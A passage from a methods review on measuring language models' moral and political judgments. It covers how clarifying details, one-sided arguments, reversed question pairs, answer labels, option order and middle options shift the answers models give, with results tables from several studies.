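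*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) also tested concrete cases, but without an abstract version for comparison. It used factorial surveys, which describe people or situations and systematically vary their attributes. Over 200 sampled answers to each description, instruction-tuned models varied less than people did, while base models were more erratic. Instruction-tuned models can therefore answer specific questions steadily, but they might have answered general ones just as steadily.

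A researcher might also try to get a model to settle on one reading of a question by asking it to explain its answer. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026), models estimated the probabilities expressed by phrases such as "very unlikely". Asking for an explanation usually reduced the variance in their estimates, but for the word "possible" the variance rose sharply in several frontier models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4. Another model sometimes misread the task and estimated how likely the prompt itself was to be naturally occurring language. Explanations can at least help researchers notice this kind of misreading, which they would miss if the model gave only a number.

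None of the studies cited here provides a controlled test of whether making contested value questions less ambiguous lowers variance. Such a test would add one detail to each of a set of broad items, keep the answer options and the numbers of items and paraphrases the same, and compare both kinds of variance before and after. It would also need control versions with irrelevant text of the same length. The closest human evidence is discouraging, since Jenke and King found no significant gain in stability from improving four survey items. Their measure could miss ambiguity, so the question remains open for people too.

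### Details that change the answer

The details that would clarify a moral question are often ones that change people's judgment of it. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, studied this with 302 of Scherrer and colleagues' difficult dilemmas. In one, the only way to save a group of hostages is to kill the leader of the gang that kidnapped them. They compared the basic version with up to three others:

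- A version that spells out the benefits adds that killing the leader could prevent further deaths and crimes.
- An emotional version adds the hostages' screams and pleas, heard on a recording.
- A relational version replaces the hostages with the respondent's own family.

They put each version to 22 models in Scherrer and colleagues' six question forms, ten times each. The added details made nearly all the models choose to break rules more often, usually by 5 to 15 percentage points. In the dilemmas about killing, the average increase was 10 points for stated benefits, 5 for emotional detail and 4 for the family tie. Models that showed a clear preference in the basic version, mostly keeping to the rules, shifted about as much as the others.

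Added details also changed people's answers. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, rule-breaking choices rose by 8.3 points with stated benefits, 10.5 with emotional detail and 12.2 with a family tie. Most of the models reacted most strongly to stated benefits, which had the smallest effect on people. The sample was small and mostly European, and the instructions told people to follow their first intuition, which may have strengthened the effects of emotional detail and family ties. Since people's answers shift too, a shift in a model's answers is not necessarily a defect.

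The three kinds of detail also differ in what they change. Replacing strangers with a family changes the facts in a way that many people think matters morally. Adding that a killing would prevent further crimes gives another reason for it. Screams on a recording add little to what a reader would already have assumed, so a shift in response to them looks more like steering. The "severe pain" in item A is both a medical fact that many people consider relevant and a description of suffering.

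Sauter and Schirmer acknowledge that they did not test morally irrelevant additions, so some of the shift might come from longer text alone. Length is less likely to explain all of it, because the family version changed the answers even though it was on average only one or two words longer than the basic version.

Explicit arguments have larger effects. In *MILLSTONE*, Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) collected 107 debates, such as whether to remove historic statues, from Encyclopaedia Britannica's ProCon website and rephrased each question neutrally. They asked each question without arguments, with equal numbers of arguments on both sides, with three arguments for one side and one for the other, and with arguments for one side only. Five models answered all the questions, and another four answered the ten on which the first five disagreed most.

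Without arguments, Claude 3.5 Haiku split evenly on whether to remove the statues. When given only arguments for removal, it supported removal every time, and when given only arguments against, it opposed removal in 97.2% of replies. The sampling variance fell from 0.25 to zero with the arguments for removal and to 0.027 with the arguments against. Variance alone is therefore a poor measure of a question's quality, because it would favor adding one-sided arguments.

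When given only arguments against the Affordable Care Act, the US health insurance law, Llama 3.1 405B took the opposing side every time. Adding one argument in favour reduced this to 6.7% of the time. A researcher who names a trade-off has to decide how many considerations to list, and for some models that decision could reverse the result.

Balanced arguments can also change whether a model answers. Claude Opus 4 refused to take a side on gun control in 83.3% of replies when the prompt contained no arguments. When Triedman and Shmatikov added arguments, even balanced ones, these refusals disappeared. The extra answers may make an item look better while changing what it measures, much as the paraphrase about God did. Arguments also don't always push a model in the expected direction. Llama 3.1 8B became 12.2% more favourable to a TikTok ban after receiving only arguments against it.

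Context can also make answers stable by supplying the opinion the question is meant to measure. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) gave models a person's answers to other questions in a survey and had them predict that person's next answer. The results were relatively stable across paraphrases, more so with real people's answers than with random ones. But the study notes that a tendency to reflect opinions from the context can be undesirable. If a researcher always supplies the same set of earlier answers, the model's stable answers may reflect the views of the person who gave them.

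### Telling clarification from steering

Adding a detail to a question can change the model's average support without steering it. If the original question mixed two readings, a detail that limits it to one of them should change the average. To distinguish clarification from steering, the researcher can write neutral, favourable and unfavourable versions of the same detail and compare the average and variance for each with those of the original question.

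In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used a similar design to study text that should have no effect. They asked moral questions both on their own and after a short story that was pleasant (such as a picnic), neutral (getting ready for work) or unpleasant (a foul smell). In scenarios with a clear right answer, unpleasant stories lowered Llama-3.2-3B's probability of following a moral rule by more than 30 points.

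The neutral stories also lowered the probability in the Llama model, and the average gap between unpleasant and neutral stories was only a little over ten points even in the most affected model. Most of Llama's fall therefore came from adding any story at all. Qwen3-4B showed the opposite pattern on a set of everyday situations. Unpleasant stories made it over 20 points more likely to call an action wrong than no story did, and over 15 points more likely than neutral stories did. GPT-4.1 often showed no significant effect. The stories averaged 941 characters, so a short clause in a survey question would probably have less effect.

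The versions of the euthanasia question should describe the same patient, request and act. The illustrative support rates below are for two imaginary models asked about the patient in item A.

| Version of the request | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (the original broad question) | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Neutral: "has repeatedly asked her doctor for a lethal injection" | 0.95 | 0.80 |
| Favourable: "has repeatedly asked her doctor to release her with a lethal injection" | 0.96 | 0.97 |
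| Unfavourable: "has repeatedly asked her doctor to kill her with a lethal injection" | 0.93 | 0.45 |

In Model 1, support rises by about the same amount in all three versions, and the gap between the favourable and unfavourable ones is only 0.03. The facts explain the change, so the detail has clarified the question. In Model 2, the gap is 0.52, so the answer depends heavily on the choice between "release" and "kill". A researcher who tried only the favourable version would have seen the variance fall from 0.238 for the broad question to 0.029 and concluded that the detail had solved the problem. The detail may also have clarified the question for Model 2, since the neutral version's variance of 0.16 is still lower than the broad question's.

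Each version needs several wordings. With the variances from the earlier example, five wordings with 20 replies each would give the difference between two versions a standard error of about 0.14, too large to distinguish a gap of 0.03 from one of 0.25. Twenty wordings with five replies each would reduce it to about 0.09. It is better still to write the rest of the question in several ways and insert all three versions into each, because any effect of the surrounding text that the versions share then cancels out. Another version with an irrelevant sentence of similar length would show how much of the change comes from added text alone.

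As with paraphrases, people who have not seen the models' answers should check that the versions state the same facts. They can also judge which version is favourable, but the model may not react as they expect. When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line in which the narrator denied doing anything wrong, the models often blamed the narrator more. The size of the gap between answers to the different versions is therefore more informative than its direction.

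If the gap is large, the researcher can look for plainer words and repeat the test. Sometimes no neutral wording exists, because each side of a dispute regards the other's vocabulary as biased. The researcher should then report the results for both vocabularies, since a single figure would depend on which one was used.

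## Reversed questions and the pull of yes and no

Even a question with neutral details is worded in one direction. It might ask "Do you approve of the doctor giving the injection?" or "Do you oppose the doctor giving the injection?" A model with a settled view of the case should say yes to one and no to the other. If it says no to both, neither answer shows what it thinks of the injection.

### Why one failed pair does not show the cause

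Suppose the researcher lists "Yes" before "No" and the model answers "No" to both questions. The model may favour the word "no" or the second option. It may also tend to reject whatever a question proposes, however the answers are worded or ordered. A single pair of questions cannot separate these explanations, because in an ordinary yes-or-no question the word, its position and the verdict all change together.

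The problem may also lie in the pair of questions. A neutral respondent could truthfully answer "no" both when asked if they approve and when asked if they oppose. If the reversal changes what happens by default, a preference for inaction can also produce two "no" answers.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, studied this preference with 218 pairs based on Scherrer and colleagues' difficult scenarios. In one pair, a friend could euthanize a badly injured deer. In the first version, the friend is waiting for instructions, and the question is whether you will have the deer euthanized. In the second, the friend will euthanize the deer unless someone intervenes, and the question is whether you will intervene. Answering "no" leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second. The table gives the results for four of the eight models.

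| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Lee and colleagues interpret answering "no" to both questions in a pair as a preference for inaction. But inaction is always the "no" answer in their pairs, so a bias toward the word "no" would produce the same answers. A respondent could also have a consistent reason for both answers, such as believing that the decision belongs to the friend. The selection procedure raised the rate of double "no" answers by favouring scenarios that divide opinion. Across the eight models, the rate averaged about 30% in the selected scenarios and 17% in a random sample of all the valid ones.

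### Stance and bias in a flip pair

Huang keeps the story fixed and changes only the form of the question. The basic unit is the flip pair, two questions about the same decision that differ in one thing that could influence the answer. In the main pairs, the difference is the verb, "approve" or "oppose".

Let p₊ be the rate of support for the injection when "yes" is the supporting answer, and p₋ the rate when "no" is the supporting answer. Then:

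> stance: z = p₊ + p₋ − 1
>
> bias: b = p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model says yes to "Do you approve?" in 90% of replies and no to "Do you oppose?" in 50%. Then z = 0.9 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.4, and b = 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Both measures run from −1 to 1. The balanced support rate, the average of the two rates, is 0.70. A researcher who asked only the first question would have reported a support rate of 0.90.

The method works because a pull toward "yes" raises support in one form and lowers it in the other. If the two effects are equal, they cancel when the two support rates are added and remain when one is subtracted from the other. Models with very different biases can therefore have the same balanced rate.

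| Yes to "approve" | No to "oppose" | Balanced support | z | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.4 | −0.6 |

When a survey asks a question and its reverse, researchers need to compare rates of support rather than rates of "yes". A model that always supports a policy will say "yes" 100% of the time when asked whether it approves of the policy and 0% of the time when asked whether it opposes it. Treating that difference as bias would make a perfectly consistent model look as biased as possible.

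### Separating position, word and verdict

Huang separates the effect of the word from the effect of its position by asking the question in both directions, each with the answers printed in both orders. The support rates below are illustrative and extend the example.

| Question | "Yes" first | "No" first |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you approve?" | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| "Do you oppose?" | 0.50 | 0.65 |
| Bias b | 0.40 | 0.10 |

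A pull toward the word "Yes" and a pull toward the first position add together when "Yes" comes first and oppose each other when "No" comes first. The word effect is half the sum of the biases measured in the two orders, (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25, and the position effect is half their difference, (0.40 − 0.10) / 2 = 0.15. The two effects add up to the 0.40 measured with the ordinary pair. The study used 12 matched versions of the pair for each dilemma, so the result doesn't depend on one phrasing.

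The word effect of 0.25 still has two possible sources. The model may favour the word "yes", or it may favour accepting the proposition, whatever word expresses acceptance. The study calls the second tendency verdict attachment. To measure it, the study has the model answer with labels, as in "'A' for yes or 'B' for no", and independently varies the verb, which label means yes, and which meaning comes first, giving eight forms.

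The researcher scores each answer as +1 if it accepts the proposition and −1 if it rejects it, then averages the scores over the eight forms. Stance, label and position each favour acceptance in half the forms and rejection in the other half, so their effects cancel and the average measures verdict attachment. To measure one of the other effects, the researcher reverses the sign of some scores before averaging. Reversing the scores on the "oppose" forms gives the stance, reversing those where B means yes gives the pull toward A, and reversing those where the accepting answer comes second gives the pull toward the first position.

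Labels can affect answers too, so a researcher should try more than one pair. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" affected models' moral answers. Huang repeated the eight-form design with numerals, plus and minus signs, and other pairs.

### What the crossed design found

The study used 20 established dilemmas about topics such as sacrificing one person to save others, redistribution and assisted dying. Each dilemma has one option that follows cost-benefit reasoning and one that follows a moral rule. A positive stance value means that a model favoured the cost-benefit option. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families answered in 23 configurations, which differed mainly in how much reasoning the researcher requested. The main results leave out two dilemmas about a vet because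 several models refused to answer them.

The 1.35 million requests make the rate for each form precise, but the confidence intervals are still based on 18 dilemmas. The table shows five of the configurations. "Apparent bias" is the bias of the ordinary pair with "Yes" first, and verdict attachment is calculated from the forms with A and B.

| Configuration | Apparent bias | Word | Position | Verdict attachment |
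|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, reasoning off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6-Luna, no reasoning | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, reasoning off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum reasoning | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |

A consistent model says yes to exactly one question in each reversed pair, so it should say yes half the time. The figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5 imply that it said yes in about 5% of replies when "Yes" came first and 26% when "No" came first. It had almost no verdict attachment, so nearly all of the bias came from the word and its position. The size of this bias is less certain, because only 43% of the sets of four matched yes-or-no forms had a readable answer to every form.

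GPT-5.6-Luna would pass an ordinary audit with reversed questions, because the interval for its result of −0.08 includes zero. When the answers were letters, however, its averages imply that it accepted the proposition in about 57% of "approve" forms and 85% of "oppose" forms. A consistent model's rates would add up to 100%. The interval for its verdict attachment runs from 0.27 to 0.58. Verdict attachment appeared with all five pairs of labels and at all three reasoning settings, ranging from 0.16 to 0.42.

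Huang describes this attachment as hidden beneath the yes-or-no result. But the word effect in a yes-or-no form already includes any attachment to the accepting verdict. If the attachment and the pull of the word itself add together, a pull of about 0.45 toward "no" must be cancelling the attachment. That fits poorly with GPT-5.6-Luna's lean of 0.29 toward "I do" over "I do not". The published results do not rule out another explanation, that the attachment arises only when the model has to translate its answer into a label, in which case nothing is hidden in the ordinary yes-or-no form.

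The study found some bias in all 23 configurations. When it corrected for the number of tests and ignored effects of 0.05 or less, 20 still had at least one clear bias component.

Requesting more reasoning often reduced the bias without removing it. Claude Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22. GPT-5.6-Luna's apparent bias stayed between −0.07 and −0.09 across the three settings, but its verdict attachment fell from 0.42 to 0.22, an improvement that a researcher measuring only apparent bias would have missed.

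### Why easy questions hide the bias

A pull toward "yes" has little room to act when a model strongly prefers one course. The study describes this with a logistic curve:

> p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s)) and p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s))

Here θ is the model's stance from a separate set of ratings, m is how strongly the pull affects it, and s controls how gradually its answers change from rejection to support. Suppose m is 0.1 and s is 0.2. At θ = 0, where the model is undecided, the two support rates are 0.62 and 0.38, a bias of 0.24. At θ = 0.8, they are 0.99 and 0.97, a bias of 0.02.

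A test of easy questions will therefore make almost any model look unbiased. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning had almost no word effect even though it was close to undecided on 17 of the 18 dilemmas, which is fairly good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash also had a small apparent bias, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, so its result is much weaker evidence of how it would handle a hard question.

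The curve works better for averages than for single questions. Huang used Claude Haiku 4.5's results to predict that the model's word effect would average −0.44 on ten new dilemmas, and the observed average was −0.49. But the correlation between predicted and observed effects on individual dilemmas was only 0.20, so a researcher can't use the curve to correct the answer to a single question.

### Checking the stance without yes or no

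The ratings behind θ avoid yes-or-no answers. In one of the 24 versions of the question, the model rates how morally acceptable a course is from 0 to 10. Other versions use a 100-point scale, reverse the scale, or have the model judge whether the course is right or should happen. The model rates the two courses in separate requests, and its stance is the difference between the ratings, rescaled to run from −1 to 1.

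Across these versions, the standard deviation of the stance was between 0.10 and 0.21, depending on the configuration. This can be roughly compared with b, because the two forms of a flip pair give stances of z + b and z − b on the scale from −1 to 1, and the standard deviation of those two stances equals the size of b. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, the standard deviation was 0.14 for ratings and 0.91 for the ordinary yes-or-no pair.

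The advantage of ratings is less clear for a typical configuration, because the median apparent bias of the yes-or-no forms was 0.11, slightly below the median spread of 0.14 for ratings. But this comparison understates the bias of the yes-or-no forms, since opposite biases on different dilemmas cancel in the average, while the spreads of the ratings do not. Ratings help most when a model has a strong yes-or-no bias, which researchers cannot know without testing for it.

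In another check, the models stated a decision in their own words, and two other models classified each reply. Both classified 97.5% of 23,035 replies as clear decisions, and they never assigned the same reply to opposite courses of action. For each configuration, the study correlated the free-text decisions with the ratings and with the balanced binary answers across the dilemmas. The median correlation was 0.87 for both comparisons.

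This is good evidence that most models have preferences among these dilemmas that do not depend on one answer format. The formats could still give different levels of support, because a correlation compares only the pattern across dilemmas. The 97.5% also does not show how often models take a side without being asked, since the prompts asked for a decision, and at least one began with "You must decide".

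### Different ways to reverse a question

Changing one verb keeps the two questions nearly identical, but a researcher can also reword the whole question. For example, "Should the doctor give the injection?" might become "Should the doctor withhold the injection?" Huang repeated the yes-or-no and label tests on three configurations using pairs reworded this way.

For GPT-5.6-Luna, verdict attachment in the forms with A and B fell from 0.42 to 0.13, with an interval that included zero, but a pull toward "no" appeared as the word effect went from −0.03 to −0.29. Apparent bias became stronger in both Claude configurations, going from −0.74 to −0.94 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

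The size of each effect therefore depends on the model and on how the question is reversed. The study's supplement limits the claim about 0.42 to pairs that change only the verb. Neither kind of pair consists of perfect opposites, because a person can be neutral between approving and opposing, and can also think that a doctor is free to take either course. A researcher who is able to should use both kinds and check whether they show the same stance.

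### Do models favour "no"?

Survey researchers have long known that people tend to agree with statements regardless of their content, with an effect of around 10%. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* tested five models for this tendency and instead reported a bias toward answering "no", whether "no" meant agreement or disagreement.

The questions concerned legal texts. A neutral version might ask whether a contract clause is valid or void, while the other versions would ask "Is this clause valid?", "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" In English, changing from the neutral version to the plain yes-or-no version increased the number of answers equivalent to the second option ("void" in this example) by 31% to 203%. The German and Polish results had no clear pattern.

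The published counts do not support a general pull toward "no". The study compares the number of "no" answers in the "disagree" version with the number of times the model chose the second option in the neutral version, but "no" in the "disagree" version means that the clause is valid, which is the first option. The flip-pair formula gives a more direct test. For each text, a consistent model answers "yes" to either "agree" or "disagree" but not both, so the two "yes" rates should add up to 100%, and any excess is a pull toward "yes".

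| Model | Yes to "agree" | Yes to "disagree" | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

By this measure, four of the models leaned toward "yes" in English and GPT-4o had almost no bias. The increase of 31% to 203% still shows that the format matters. But the neutral question always listed the option corresponding to "yes" first, so a bias toward the first option could have inflated that option's count. These questions also have correct answers, unlike contested value questions.

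The large word effects in some Claude configurations are better evidence of a negative pull, and an audit of negated moral statements may be too. In the audit, *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, Elkins and Chun (2026) tested 16 models on 14 dilemmas. The models had to agree or disagree with a statement that someone should do something, such as rob a store to pay for a daughter's surgery, and with its negated version, that they should not. Each model answered each version 30 times at temperature 0.7.

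| Models | Agreed with "should" | Agreed with "should not" | b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four small open models | 24% | 23% | −0.54 |
| Eight US commercial models | 25% | 66% | −0.08 |
| Four Chinese models | 37% | 79% | +0.16 |

Elkins and Chun count disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action, so they report that the small models' endorsement rose from 24% to 77%. Put more simply, these models disagreed with about three-quarters of the statements, whether the wording was "should" or "should not". Elkins and Chun suggest that the models ignored the word "not", but a pull toward "disagree" would produce the same averages. The design can't separate these causes because the two versions differ only in polarity.

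Counting endorsements this way also led to a misreading of the answers to one dilemma, in which a soldier must decide whether to fire on a building that shelters probable terrorists and probable civilians. The small models always agreed that the soldier should fire and always disagreed that the soldier should not. Those answers are consistent, but the study presents them as an example of the models ignoring the negation.

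Two annotators found a further problem with forced agreement when they classified 198 replies, including the reasons the models gave. The agree-or-disagree count treated 102 replies as endorsements, but 39 of them did not endorse the action, and in 25 the reasoning opposed it. The models had to choose before they wrote their reasons, which may explain some of the conflicts. After weighting, human-coded endorsement was 34% for "should" and 26% for "should not". This gap was much smaller than the small models' gap in the simple count, and it ran in the opposite direction.

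A respondent who thinks an action is permissible but not required can coherently disagree with both statements. The annotators found this position in only one of 198 replies, so it probably explains little of the inconsistency in these data. It might be more common on other subjects, such as a patient's right to refuse treatment.

### What balancing removes and what it leaves

Averaging over both directions of a question removes any pull that adds as much support in one form as it takes away in the other, including verdict attachment. Balancing only the printed order and the labels does not remove it. In the forms with A and B, GPT-5.6-Luna's average support for the cost-benefit course would be about 57% if the question used only "approve". Including the "oppose" forms lowers it to 36%, which reverses the majority.

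Even after balancing, a strong bias makes any stance look weaker than it would in an unbiased model. In the logistic model with θ = 0.3 and s = 0.2, support is 0.82 when there is no bias. With a strong bias of m = 0.8, the two forms have support rates of about 1.00 and 0.08, which average to 0.54. The balanced rate has moved most of the way to an even split, although the stance has not changed.

A balanced rate of 0.50 is especially hard to interpret. If both forms of the question have a rate of 0.50, the model's answers are evenly split whichever way the question runs. If the rates are 1.00 and 0.00, the model says yes to both forms, and the pair provides no evidence of a stance. A researcher who reports only the average would describe both models as moderate. Similarly, a model that says no to every question would score 0.50 on every balanced item in a questionnaire.

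The model may also have a stance that this format doesn't show. Since both rates lie between 0 and 1, the sizes of z and b cannot add up to more than 1. When "Yes" came first, Claude Sonnet 4.5's average bias was −0.91, so its average stance could be at most 0.09 in size. Its ratings of the same dilemmas ranged from −0.95 to +0.67, so near-even yes-or-no results would have hidden some strong preferences.

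For this reason, researchers should report z and b together for each item. If b is larger than z in absolute value, the majority answers to the two forms support opposite sides. In the robbery dilemma, the US commercial models in Elkins and Chun's audit agreed 40% of the time with the statement that the man should rob the store, and disagreed 98% of the time with the statement that he should not. That makes z 0.38 and b −0.58. The balanced rate is 69% in favour of robbery, even though the direct statement did not get majority agreement. Averaging the two forms cannot show whether the models favour the robbery, so the researcher needs ratings or a free-text decision before reporting a stance.

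## Answer options and how the answer is collected

A rating scale avoids the words "yes" and "no", but the researcher still has to choose the number of points, their labels, which end comes first, and whether to include a middle option or a "don't know". Each of these choices can change the model's answer, and so can the method of collecting it.

*Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber, 2026) tested three small models on the same questions about gender, presented as multiple-choice questions, agreement scales and open questions. The format substantially altered the results and sometimes reversed rankings. One passage describes a girl who finds her maths class too easy and a boy who fears failing because maths is too hard. Asked who is bad at maths, Gemma-3-12B chose "Undetermined" in the multiple-choice format but answered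 "The boy" when the question was open. On the agreement scale, it strongly disagreed that the boy is bad at maths.

In *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) report the most detailed test of answer options on value questions. They gave 62 World Values Survey items to nine models from 2024 and varied each item in ten ways. Four changes concerned the answer options: reversing them, removing "don't know", adding or removing a middle option, and adding a sentence that urged the model to answer. Five changed the question through typing errors, synonyms or paraphrase, and the last combined a paraphrase with reversed options. Every prompt required the model to reply with only the label of one option. They collected 25 replies to each form, for a total of 167,400 simulated interviews.

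For six of the models, the table shows the share of items on which the 25 replies had exactly the same distribution before and after the change.

| Model | Options reversed | "Don't know" removed | Middle option added or removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 69% | 76% | 55% |
| Mistral-7B | 68% | 81% | 53% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 50% | 73% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 32% | 48% | 45% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8% | 39% | 27% |
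| Llama-3.2-1B | 0% | 11% | 3% |

Rupprecht and colleagues conclude that larger models are generally more robust, although Mistral-7B did better than the 70-billion-parameter Llama on two of these three changes. Their measure is also very strict. If a model chose one of two options 90% of the time regardless of order, two sets of 25 replies would match exactly only about 19% of the time, so the model would seem to react to the order on about four items out of five. The smaller models gave more varied replies to identical prompts, so sampling variance must explain part of their low scores. Asking the original form another 25 times would have shown how much.

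### The number of scale points

For nearly all of the nine models, the share of unchanged distributions fell as the scale got longer, and Rupprecht and colleagues recommend short scales. But a longer scale spreads the replies over more options, which makes exact matches rarer even when a change has no effect. The items with long scales also covered different topics from those with short ones.

The same problem affects a comparison in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026), which tested 19 model configurations on healthcare scenarios. The median share of replies that gave the most common answer ranged from 68% to 84% on five-point questions and from 63% to 73% on seven-point questions. The paper attributes part of the difference to having more answer options, but the questions also differed.

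A short scale can make answers look more stable simply by merging them. This would happen if a model answered 6 (30% of the time), 7 (50%) and 8 (20%) on a ten-point scale and the researcher merged neighbouring points.

| Scale | Replies | Share giving the most common answer | Chance that two replies match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten points | 30%, 50%, 20% | 50% | 0.38 |
| Five points | 30%, 70% | 70% | 0.58 |
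| Two points | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |

The two-point scale removes all the variation, along with the information about how strongly the model supports the statement. Two or four points are enough to find out only which side a model takes. To measure strength, it is better to keep more points and calculate how far apart the replies are, because counting exact matches penalises long scales.

A model may not treat a five-point scale as a merged version of a ten-point one, so researchers should test scales of different lengths on the same item. Merzlyakova and colleagues used scales of 2, 4, 5, 9 and 10 points, each in both directions. To do this with OpinionQA, they had to turn every answer option into a separate statement. For example, one question asks whether men or women in high political office are better at being honest, or whether there is no difference. One of the resulting statements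 is "Men in high political offices are better at being honest and ethical". The original question allows only one choice, but a model can agree with both this statement and the contradictory one about women. Only about 40% of OpinionQA's original answer sets form an ordered scale, so for the others, a change in the answers may come from the conversion rather than the scale.

### Labels

The letter or number beside an option can affect a model's answer, because the model has to connect each label with its option and labels can have associations of their own. Numbers are especially risky because they have an order. In the World Values Survey item on the importance of family, 1 means "very important" and 4 means "not important at all", so a model that treats higher numbers as "more" would give the opposite of its intended answer.

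Kandlinger, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Give Consistent Opinions?*, varied the labels, wording and order of answer scales together. They gave each of 1,235 OpinionQA questions five reworded scales and six option orders, in four label formats. They tested eight open-weight models, each in a base and an instruction-tuned version. The base models tended to choose options near the start, changed their answers when the labels changed, and sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question. Instruction tuning cut the variance by about half.

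Moore and colleagues found the reverse on related questions, where base models were more consistent than tuned ones. The results may conflict because the studies tested different kinds of variation. To answer consistently when a scale is reworded, a model must be able to handle the format, which instruction tuning teaches. Consistency across five different questions about euthanasia depends on more than following the format.

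When the options appeared in random order, the tuned models answered more consistently without labels. Kandlinger and colleagues suggest that omitting labels removes conflicts between a label and the option it stands for. On this evidence, a researcher who shuffles the options should have the model write out the chosen option in words. If the method requires labels, the researcher can vary them independently of the order, as in Huang's eight-form design.

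### Option order

All nine models in Rupprecht and colleagues' study chose the first option more often after the researchers moved it to the end of the list. The increase ranged from 5% to 2,027%, and was largest for Llama-3.1-8B, which chose the option about 21 times as often. These percentages depend on how often the model chose the option before the move. A rise of 20 percentage points is a 2,000% increase if the option started at 1% of replies, but only a 50% increase if it started at 40%.

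Reversing the list also moved "don't know" from the end to the beginning. Llama-3.1-8B often gave no substantive answer in more than 30% of replies, so some of its increase may be replies that switched from "don't know" to "very important". That would still fit a pull toward the last position, but it would exaggerate how far order shifts answers along the scale. Keeping "don't know" at the end of both lists would separate the two effects.

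The numbers beside the options may also have affected the answers. In the study's printed example, each option keeps its number when the order is reversed, so the list counts down from 4 to 1, but the study describes its method as renumbering the options from 1. If the options were renumbered, a preference for high numbers would look the same as a preference for the last position.

People tend to favour early options in written surveys and late ones in spoken surveys. Models also differ in which options they favour, as the base models that favoured early ones show. The effect appears in more than one survey. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) found that answers to GlobalOpinionQA questions varied greatly between ascending and descending scales. A researcher therefore has to measure the effect for each model instead of applying a standard correction.

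To balance an ordered scale, the researcher presents it in one direction in half of the requests and reverses it in the other half. If a model's average agreement is 4.1 when "strongly agree" comes last and 3.3 when it comes first, the balanced figure is 3.7, with a position effect of 0.4 in each direction. As with flip pairs, the researcher should report both figures.

Reversing the options cannot detect a bias toward the middle position, because the third of five options stays third. A model that always picks the third option will look neutral and perfectly consistent. For options without a natural order, the researcher can rotate the list (ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC), which puts every option in every position once. Merzlyakova and colleagues used rotations and reversed lists for their multiple-choice questions.

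Order effects can also combine with changes in wording. Rupprecht and colleagues found that, in eight of the nine models, reversing the options and paraphrasing the question together changed more answer distributions than any other variation tested. A researcher who balances the order under only one wording may therefore miss part of the effect.

### A middle option

Changing a four-point scale to a five-point one moved the average answer of all nine models towards the centre. On other scales, answers from the larger models and Mistral-7B also moved towards the centre, while those from the smaller models moved inconsistently or not at all. With eleven options, every model except Llama-3.2-1B chose the middle one significantly more often than any other.

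A shift like this is not necessarily an error. Suppose a model agrees in 60% of replies and disagrees in 40% when it has to take a side. If half of each group becomes neutral when a middle option is added, the result is 30% agreement, 50% neutral and 20% disagreement. Agreement is no longer the majority answer, but the ratio of agreement to disagreement is still three to two. Reporting the share of neutral answers separately from the split among the rest makes the two versions of the scale comparable.

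Rupprecht and colleagues also found that the models chose the middle option more often than they would if every option were equally likely. This is weak evidence of bias, because a respondent with moderate views would do the same. A language model wrote middle options for the scales that lacked one, and some fit badly. For example, it added "Neutral" between "rather important" and "not very important" on the importance scale, but "neutral" is not a level of importance.

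In *Are LLMs ready for HARDCHOICES?*, Nikolaev (2026) used a five-point scale between two opposed stances on issues such as sex work and nuclear power. He found that models rarely declared neutrality but often gave incoherent answers.

A middle answer could mean that the respondent is indifferent, is undecided, or thinks the answer depends on the case. On the euthanasia item, the researcher could label the middle option "neither acceptable nor unacceptable" and add a separate option, "it depends on the circumstances". If many replies are "it depends", the item is probably underspecified, and the researcher should split it into narrower cases before interpreting the average.

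### A "don't know" or refusal option

Human respondents who cannot choose "don't know" often move to the middle of the scale, which survey researchers call opinion floating. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B showed a weak shift toward the middle when Rupprecht and colleagues removed the option. Llama-3.3-70B and Phi-3.5-mini hardly changed, but less than 10% of their replies lacked a substantive answer, so few replies could shift.

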